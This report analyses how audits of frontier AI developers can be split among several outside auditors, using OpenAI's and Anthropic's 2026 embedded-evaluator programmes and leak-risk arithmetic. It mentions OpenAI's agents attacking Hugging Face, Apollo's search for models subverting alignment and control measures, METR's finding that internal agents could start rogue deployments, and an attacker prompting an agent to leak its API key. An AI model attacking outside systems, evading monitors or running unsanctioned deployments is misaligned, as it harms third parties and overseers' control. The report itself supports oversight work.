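# Splitting the audit of a frontier AI developer among several auditors

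## What a split audit is and what it has to cover

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best current performance. In an audit, an outside body called the auditor uses non-public information to check whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. A claim is any statement that an outsider with the right access could test, for instance that the company monitors every internal use of its strongest model. OpenAI calls the auditor an "assessor", and Anthropic calls it an "evaluator".

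In a split audit, or compartmentalised audit, several auditors examine different parts of the company and none of them sees all of it. Each auditor's compartment consists of the systems, records and staff it may see.

The reason to split an audit is to protect the developer's secrets. A developer holds files that a rival company or a foreign intelligence service would want, and each outsider with access to them increases the risk of a leak. But splitting also makes it harder to find cross-boundary risks, which are problems that come to light only when somebody combines facts from two compartments. For example, a monitoring log might show an unexplained gap and the computing records might show a large job running during the same hours, though neither record is alarming alone.

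### Auditing a company and testing a model

Most outside scrutiny of frontier AI has consisted of tests on single models. At the end of 2025, most testers still had roughly the same access as an ordinary user. They sent prompts through an API, the interface other software uses to query a model, and recorded the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practice of the developers that belong to this industry body and groups such work by function. Outsiders may confirm the developer's own tests by repeating or reviewing them, test the model with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks. The document explicitly excludes "broader AI auditing practices".

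An accurate test can still give a misleading picture of the company. Developers keep many models, including unreleased research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so a good result for the flagship does not necessarily apply to the rest. The same model may also behave differently once engineers connect a new tool to it or relax a filter. Components that are safe alone can be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help to carry it out inside an automated system that chains many small steps. Strong defences around the public product also offer little protection if the stored weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are easy to steal, since a thief can run the model without the company's filters.

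An audit has to cover the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. An auditor who examines the hardware may find unannounced training runs, because they still use chips. Governance matters partly because an auditor who knows who wrote a document, and under what pressure, can judge how far to believe it. The relevant risks are deliberate misuse, behaviour that neither developer nor user intended, theft or sabotage of the company's assets, and harms from people's interactions with the systems, such as emotional dependence.

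Some reviews that look like audits are narrower in scope. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes one in which an outside party checks whether a company is following its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage severe risks. Such a review is easier to specify because the standard already exists. But its value depends on that standard, and a company that has promised very little can comply easily.

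### The information an audit needs

An auditor may ask for many things, and the reasons for guarding them differ. These differences matter when dividing an audit, because a leak of security plans would do a different kind of damage from a leak of board minutes.

| Information | What an auditor can check with it | Why it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Model internals: weights, internal activity, versions without safeguards | Whether a dangerous ability lies beneath the trained refusals | Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's controls |
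| Training records: data, methods, logs | How the company made the model, and whether its description is accurate | Trade secrets; privacy law also restricts access to some datasets |
| Compute accounts: what each block of chips did, and when | Whether there are large undisclosed training runs | They show the scale and timing of unannounced projects |
| Security documents | Whether an intruder or an insider could steal or alter a model | An attacker could use them as a guide |
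| Incident reports | Whether failures recur, and whether the company fixed them | They may describe a working attack, identify customers or support a lawsuit |
| Decision logs: release checklists, minutes, escalations | Whether managers followed the company's own rules | They contain commercial plans and legal exposure |
| Staff interviews | Whether practice matches written policy | Employees may fear retaliation, and may reveal matters outside the agreed subject |

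Interviews are harder to split among auditors than documents are. A company can restrict a file to one compartment, but an engineer who works on both training and security knows about both, and a good interviewer will ask follow-up questions that may cross from one to the other.

An auditor's findings can be as sensitive as the material behind them. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues pointed out in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that a test exposing flaws in a highly capable model may also show how to misuse it for cyberattacks or weapons. They also worried that test results could end up in later training data. An auditor's nationality can matter too, because export controls may bar a company from showing certain information to foreign nationals. The auditor's other clients can also matter if it works for competing developers and its staff carry ideas from one to another.

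The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, holds that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with particular protection for training data and model weights. That rule is workable for a test with a fixed question. It is harder to apply in an audit, because the auditor often learns what information was necessary only after seeing something unexpected. A company that decides this in advance therefore partly limits what the auditor can find.

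### Four ways to arrange the work

One auditor can have full access. Several auditors can also take a compartment each, either with a lead auditor that combines the others' findings and signs the overall conclusion, or without a lead, each reporting on its own part. In a duplicated audit, two or more auditors examine the same thing independently.

Splitting an audit and duplicating it both involve several auditors, but they have opposite effects on secrecy. Suppose that an audit has four parts, that each part takes a team of twelve, and that everyone on an auditor's staff can see whatever that auditor receives. Twelve is the upper figure that Stein and colleagues assume for gathering evidence on a single threat in some resource-intensive audits; the rest of the example is invented.

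| Arrangement | People who see a given secret | Auditors that see the whole company | Who signs an overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor with full access | 48 | 1 | That auditor |
| Split audit with a lead auditor | 12, plus the lead's staff where the findings disclose it | 0 | The lead auditor |
| Split audit without a lead auditor | 12 | 0 | Nobody |
| Duplicated audit by two auditors | 96 | 2 | Each signs its own |

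In general, if a full examination takes *P* people, dividing it into *k* equal compartments exposes each secret to *P*/*k* of them, while having *d* auditors each examine the whole company exposes each secret to *d* × *P* people. The two methods can be combined: with two independent teams in each of the four compartments, 24 people would see each secret, still half as many as with one full-access auditor.

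The arithmetic somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because a single auditor can also keep its teams apart so that only twelve people need to see a given secret. But that auditor's managers and computers would still hold all of the company's secrets, whereas in a split audit no outside organisation holds them all. The number of people who see a given secret rises again if there is overlap, meaning material that the audit's designers deliberately place in more than one compartment. It also rises if a lead auditor insists on reading the evidence behind the findings. If the lead may read all of that evidence, the audit is no longer split in the strict sense and is an ordinary audit with specialist subcontractors.

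When two auditors examine the same model and one makes a mistake, their disagreement reveals it. A split audit lacks this check because only one auditor examines each part.

### Where the idea stands

The idea has a very short history in writing on AI. A proposal for frontier AI auditing published in January 2026 mentions audit compartmentalisation in a single sentence, as one of several existing ways to give auditors secure access, alongside methods from corporate mergers such as "clean rooms" for confidential data. Its glossary adds a one-line definition, and the only reference for that definition is a US government report on hardware security for cloud computing, an unlikely source of experience in dividing up an audit. The proposal does not discuss where to draw the boundaries between auditors or what each auditor may tell the others.

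Much of the same proposal weighs against splitting an audit for secrecy. It mainly warns against treating one part of a company as if it stood for the whole, and it calls for a lead auditor to take responsibility for both scope and conclusions. It does favour bringing in specialists from several organisations, but because few auditors have all the skills. Dividing the work by expertise leaves the lead free to see whatever it needs, whereas dividing it for secrecy is meant to keep information from somebody.

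Stein and colleagues come closer to saying who should examine what. They compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts, and used them to develop a three-step decision procedure. The first step is to judge how critical the audit is, based mainly on the level and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking claims and the sensitivity of the information. The second is to identify who has the necessary staff, skill and access, or could acquire them efficiently. The third is to use both answers to identify the suitable auditor.

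Applied to AI, the procedure would have public bodies take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests need "white-box" access, meaning a view of the model's inner workings, or "gray-box" access, meaning a partial view. Private auditors under public oversight would handle governance, most security work and "black-box" tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. The paper estimates that the public bodies would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States.

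This division of labour is useful, but it has two limits here. The study describes how existing regimes divide the work and, as it states, does not measure which of them catch more problems. It also does not propose to keep any auditor from seeing the whole, since it recommends giving public bodies access to information from both developers and private auditors, which a public body could in principle use to assemble everything. Security audits also fit the scheme poorly. The study assigns them to the private market because the methods are mature, yet it also classes them as sensitive for national security and makes an exception for certain kinds without saying exactly which.

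### How much assurance, and who requires it

The January 2026 proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they can support, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months, covers one system and relies heavily on what the company says. An AAL-2 audit takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. An AAL-3 audit lasts several years, and the auditors have authority to examine any system, process or decision. An AAL-4 audit is continuous and is meant to hold up even if a well-resourced company tries to deceive its auditors. The proposal estimates costs of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and up to several million dollars a year for the top two levels, but calls these estimates very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and it judged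 AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Auditors get more access at each level, so the case for splitting an audit is stronger at the higher levels, where an incomplete view also does the most harm to the conclusion.

The law has begun to require outside audits, at a modest level. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first US law to mandate them for large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that these developers must retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's framework requirements, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.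 Those requirements cover much more than model tests. A developer's framework must address the assessment and mitigation of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

DLA Piper (2026) reports that under the Illinois law, the auditor gets all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security protocols and confidentiality requirements. A developer that wanted to split its audit could cite those protocols, while an auditor that objected could point to the words "all necessary".

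Elsewhere in the United States the plans are less advanced. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. A Virginia law, SB 384, requires state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations is feasible. California's 2026 auditing laws, the White House Accord of September 2026 (a pledge by companies) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also call for outside scrutiny.

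### Coverage, leakage and accountability

The four arrangements differ on three measures. Coverage is how much of the company, including the connections between its parts, at least one auditor examines with enough access to find a problem. Four auditors who each thoroughly examine a different quarter of the company cover every part but may cover none of the connections.

Leakage is the harm that would result if the developer's secrets got out through an auditor's staff or computers. It depends on how many people see each secret and how much any one of them could piece together. It is greatest in a duplicated audit and least in a split audit with little overlap.

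Accountability means being able to identify, after an audit misses a problem, which body should have found it. With one auditor, this is usually clear. In a split audit without a lead auditor, the auditors may all do their own parts correctly and still miss a problem that none of them was assigned to look for.

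## How OpenAI and Anthropic divide access among outside auditors

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each began letting several outside auditors work inside the company, with access that varied by auditor. OpenAI's arrangement amounts to a split audit without a lead auditor. Anthropic gives one auditor roughly the access of an employee and the others much less, which is closer to having a single auditor with full access and a few specialists.

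Both arrangements followed promises the companies made in September, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic pledged to bring in "embedded" evaluators, meaning outside staff who work on the premises and use the company's internal tools. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord, which commits them to independent assessment in more general terms.

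### The four auditors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The first assessments concern alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and the safeguards around models during training and internal use. OpenAI said it would give each auditor some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). Access differs a good deal between auditors.

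Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or about 24 person-months of work. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that align or control it or its successors. Apollo will test four claims:

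1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The claims depend on each other. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence for the third claim if the fourth is false, because OpenAI might have missed any attempts. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised to give Apollo selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of changes to training, and the behaviour that monitoring systems flagged. OpenAI may still withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property,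 as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, plans two assessments. The first covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores for the results. METR will be able to query relevant checkpoints from the run, read records of the model's attempts and see what OpenAI's monitors recorded. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, but this phase does not cover other runs. The second assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring, but in November METR and OpenAI had only a preliminary agreement on it.

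In October, METR had argued that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI conceded, in a footnote that Mother Jones highlighted, that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had outlined.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December 2026. The team will judge how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). It will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and to their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). It may also read selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and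 testing, and safety case documents, which set out the company's argument that a system is safe enough. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how any refusals affected its conclusions.

Goodfire is the hardest of the four to classify. It works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, and its researchers will use its own software to monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for the findings, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire still counts as an auditor in the broad sense, but it is not well placed to vouch for a training run that it helped to repair.

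### Talking to staff and publishing the results

OpenAI controls who works on some of these teams and whom they may interview. It must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo may speak freely only with employees on a list that OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), republished by Boise State Public Radio, reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that auditors may ask to speak with people who are not on the list.

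A second rule governs how Apollo can use what it hears. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo may publish this if it can establish the fact independently, for instance from logs it is allowed to read. Otherwise it needs an attestation, a formal statement by OpenAI confirming the point. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it may not publish what the engineer said.

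The rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken and an offhand remark is poor evidence. But its effect depends on how much else the auditor can see. An auditor with wide access could usually check the engineer's story itself. Apollo has narrower access, so the relevant log is more likely to be outside its compartment. In that case, the company being audited decides whether the fact becomes public.

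OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce likewise has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

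Transluce also agreed not to publish results about internal-only models, so its public findings will cover only models that OpenAI has already released. The programme as a whole, however, is about training and internal use, where unreleased models are the main concern. Transluce could therefore find a serious problem in an unreleased model and be unable to tell the public.

Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee hears disputes over access and redactions that Transluce cannot settle with its contact at the company, and Transluce may also go to it directly. The committee is above OpenAI's management but still within OpenAI's own governance.

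### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's auditors differ in how much they may see and how freely they may publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Instead, it would show the material to outside evaluators, who would share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

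In the first tier, an auditor investigates a narrow subject and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in this tier. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that SecureBio had published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and was examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August edition. Anthropic may give SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that work is finished.

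An auditor in the second tier receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the auditor can challenge them publicly. In the accounts published that week, Anthropic had not publicly assigned anyone to this tier.

The third tier has similar publication rights and much wider access, and METR was the only auditor in it in October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Since METR has the widest access, auditors in lower tiers presumably do not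 see this material either.

METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions within narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Anthropic likened the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank does not choose its regulator, so the comparison fits METR's daily presence on site better than its legal position.

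Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was working on a partnership with Anthropic that would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic said that all its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty therefore belongs in the first or second tier, but it is unclear which. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

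### Who sees what

The table compares the published terms and omits Faculty because its access is unknown. "Staff level" means roughly the access Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, and a question mark means the public descriptions leave the answer unclear.

| Information | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic |
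|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Selected models and checkpoints | ? | Checkpoints from one run | At least one model | Staff level | ? |
| Inner workings of models | ? | Yes | ? | Chains of thought | Staff level, without architecture | ? |
| Training records | Relevant data and changes to training | Training runs | Records of one run | Transcripts from past runs | Staff level | ? |
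| Internal safety evaluations | Relevant results | ? | Records of one run | Selected evaluations; safety case documents | Staff level | Chemical and biological chapter of the risk report |
| Monitoring records | Systems and flagged behaviour | ? | Records of one run | ? | Staff level | ? |
| Conversations with staff | Approved list | ? | ? | Approved researchers | Yes | ? |
| Internal Slack messages | **No** | **No** | **No** | **No** | ? | ? |
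| Compute accounts, company security plans, board papers | Outside remit | Outside remit | Outside remit | Outside remit | ? | Outside remit |
| Customer data and legal advice | ? | ? | ? | ? | **No** | **No** |
| Task of combining all the findings | Not assigned | Not assigned | Not assigned | Not assigned | Not assigned | Not assigned |

At OpenAI, the gaps are largest outside alignment. The four remits focus on how models behave, and together they leave out most of the hardware, security and governance that a company-wide audit would cover. None of them would cover a large undisclosed training run, for example.

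The programme is also narrower than one proposed minimum. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommended that developers start with three areas: model alignment, the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, and the security controls and permissions that limit those agents. OpenAI's auditors cover alignment from several angles, and METR and Apollo both touch on monitoring, but no auditor's stated subject is security controls and permissions. The paper also recommended continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, whereas Apollo's work at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks.

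Within alignment, the auditors' subjects overlap. Apollo, Goodfire and METR all look at training, so one might catch something that another missed, although they will not necessarily look at the same run. One auditor's work may also directly affect another's conclusions. Apollo's second claim is that strong evaluations do not bring out subversion, and Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's evaluations can capture deception at all. If Transluce finds that they cannot, Apollo will need to know before it relies on any of them.

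Neither company has publicly assigned anyone to combine such findings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will hold Transluce's full report and could compare it with others it receives, but that task is not in the terms Transluce published. At Anthropic, METR is the natural candidate because it could probably examine most of what SecureBio sees. But METR's job is to publish its own assessments, and nobody has asked it to sign a conclusion that also covers SecureBio's and Faculty's work.

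### Why the companies use several auditors

Neither company calls its arrangement compartmentalised or gives secrecy between auditors as a reason for it. OpenAI says it wants an assessment ecosystem with "diverse expertise and approaches", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, which seems inconsistent with trying to keep its main evaluator from seeing the whole.

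Specialisation explains much of the pattern. Goodfire has tools for looking inside models, Apollo has long worked on deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio has expertise in biology. Capacity probably matters too, since Apollo needs six people for four months to examine a single family of risks. Anthropic has said it may widen SecureBio's access after the current review, which suggests that its tiers also reflect how far each relationship has developed.

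Still, fear of leaks did shape the terms. In October, Reuters reported in the story NDTV carried that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. According to one person familiar with the talks, the main sticking point was that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks. Developers also worried that an auditor's staff might take proprietary information to a rival, according to the Reuters story *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* in The Straits Times. OpenAI's rule of giving each auditor what its evaluation needs limits how much any one person could take, though OpenAI may not have adopted it for that purpose.

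The two explanations would lead to different rules about contact between auditors. A developer that hired four specialists only for their skills would benefit from letting them share findings. A developer that wanted to keep any outsider from piecing together all the information would forbid such sharing. The published terms cover disclosure to OpenAI, its board committee and the public, but not contact between auditors.

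### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics of OpenAI's programme compared it with what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the auditors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees point out what an auditor has missed. She also noted that none of the auditors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

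Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He was one of three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in a dispute over information handling. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the access of an employee "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He also said that Altman had overpromised and that OpenAI wanted to withdraw the promise quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that a company should not be able to set different terms for each of its assessors.

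OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the auditors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also pointed to the process that lets auditors obtain statements about things they have learned informally. In these replies, it did not dispute that the auditors lack access to Slack.

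The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz praised the choice of auditors and welcomed the programme, but came to the same conclusion. He also observed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which it plausibly does, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

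It is harder to say what OpenAI should have done instead. Giving all four auditors an employee's access would come close to duplicating the audit and would expose each secret to four outside teams. Giving it to one auditor would risk much less leakage and meet most of Von Arx's and Korbak's objections. Anthropic did this with METR, which was also negotiating with OpenAI that autumn. METR therefore has staff-level access at Anthropic but access to only a single training run at OpenAI. Its competence cannot explain that difference, which depends on what each developer was willing to agree to.

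### One auditor across four developers

METR had earlier tried a very different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR alone examined one kind of risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The risk was a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run on their own inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving.

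METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public facts could be published. METR used the approved facts in an industry-wide report, which the companies had no right to approve. The companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them very hard to shut down.

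METR asked four companies the same questions, so it could judge whether a problem was peculiar to one of them or common to the industry. The four auditors at OpenAI cannot judge this from their work there, however well they know the company. But METR examined only one risk, and it held sensitive information from four direct competitors at once, so a leak from METR could have harmed them all.

The public learned less from the comparison than METR did. Participants could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR said that it depended on good relations with the developers, needed a fairly strong reason to contest a redaction, and tried not to invite striking comparisons between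 companies. It acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

A shorter exercise that summer examined a single company, OpenAI, in more depth. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. They could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The researchers had no right to disclose the redactions independently.

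### The first results

METR published its findings on Anthropic on 5 November, before any of the four assessors at OpenAI was due to report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI.

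METR could share the assessment's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

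A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Someone who read only the public report could not have discovered this, which is the strongest evidence so far that deep access changes what an auditor concludes.

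Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have been commercially damaging and would have shown other developers how to go faster. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he added that the work had begun before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them.

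That separation matters because the publication terms differ. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but under the third-tier terms it can redact only narrow categories fixed beforehand. Those categories may still prove broad in practice if they cover the commercial details Anthropic removed in November. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator should show how much more of its evidence reaches the public. The access itself may change at OpenAI, which intends to follow its six-week pilot with Transluce with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the two have not settled the details.

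## Deciding whether to split: the effect on leaks

Having each auditor examine only part of the company, as OpenAI does, may reduce the risk of leaks, depending on how the secrets would get out.

### How information gets out of an audit

Some leaks happen because one person takes a bribe or is careless. In July 2025, for example, Surge AI, a contractor that helps to train AI models, left a spreadsheet about its work on Anthropic's Claude in an open Google Drive folder. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites that workers could use and more than 50 that they had to avoid. It stayed public until reporters pointed it out. Surge was not an auditor, but auditors store similar documents in much the same way.

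Hackers can also break into an audit firm and take whatever it has stored. METR had two near-misses of this kind in 2026. In one, METR (2026) reports, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the software, most of which an AI had written, silently turned off the login. In March an attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal its API key, the credential for querying a developer's models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, all on publicly available models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal evaluations also generate heavy traffic and strange errors.

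In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public servers and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally opened a route into a database of unpublished results, which was meant to hold only output from non-sensitive models but also held some sensitive output. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered the flaw, and it believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information to the attackers. Even so, METR's internal barrier between sensitive and non-sensitive output had failed without anyone noticing.

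An auditor's employee can carry knowledge to a rival developer without taking any files. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had discussed having their own employees watch the auditors at work to prevent this. They had also discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The companies' replies to Reuters were about publication rather than these measures. Anthropic said "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

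Published details can reveal more together than they do separately. Suppose one auditor's report mentions 20,000 chips, another mentions a 60-day training run, and a third mentions that the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. If each chip is rated at 10^15 operations a second, a rival can multiply these figures and learn that the run took about 4 × 10^25 operations, which none of the reports disclosed. Splitting an audit makes this kind of leak harder to prevent because no auditor knows what the others are about to publish, so the developer has to check all the drafts against each other.

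### A worked example with 24 people

Suppose a fictional developer's audit needs 24 staff and has four equal compartments. This example assumes that each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking what they see during the audit, and that one person's leak does not change the chance of another's. If *n* people can see a compartment, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.995^*n*.

| | All 24 see everything | Six people per compartment | Six per compartment, plus a lead team of three that sees everything |
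|---|---|---|---|
| People who see a given compartment | 24 | 6 | 9 |
| Chance that a given compartment leaks | 11.3% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Chance that all four compartments leak | 11.3% | Below 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| Chance that somebody leaks something | 11.3% | 11.3% | 12.7% |

Splitting the audit makes each leak smaller, but it doesn't make a leak less likely, because the same 24 people are involved either way. On average, the developer loses 0.45 compartments with full access and 0.12 with the split. Adding a lead team brings back a 1.5% chance of losing everything at once.

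The example's assumptions favor splitting in two ways. First, four separate firms would probably need more people than one firm, because they cannot lend each other staff. With eight people per compartment, the chance that a given compartment leaks rises to 3.9%, and the chance that somebody leaks something rises to 14.8%. Second, the example treats bribery as random, but a spy would look for the person who sees the most, and that person is easy to identify in a split audit with a lead team.

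A single firm can get the same 3.0% by dividing the work among its own staff, and METR already does something similar. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can query it or see its answers. Each such model gets an animal codename, which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows the model. METR also makes a separate copy of its software for each evaluation, and only the people on that project can open it.

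To guard against careless mistakes, METR also has new staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and it keeps a log of lapses and near-misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes revealing names in calendar entries, holding sensitive discussions in rooms with poor soundproofing, and betting on public prediction markets about topics on which staff may have inside knowledge. Staff should not even confirm that METR lacks access to something, because a listener can then work out by elimination what it does have access to.

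Using several firms therefore helps mainly against dangers that affect a whole organisation, such as a hack or a dishonest manager.

### When hackers break into the firm

Suppose each compartment is worth one unit to a thief, and hackers have a 2% chance of breaking into any given audit firm. If one firm holds all four compartments, the expected loss is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 units. If four firms hold one compartment each, the expected loss is still 4 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.08 units. Each break-in exposes a quarter as much, but the chance that hackers break into at least one firm rises from 2% to 7.8% because there are four targets.

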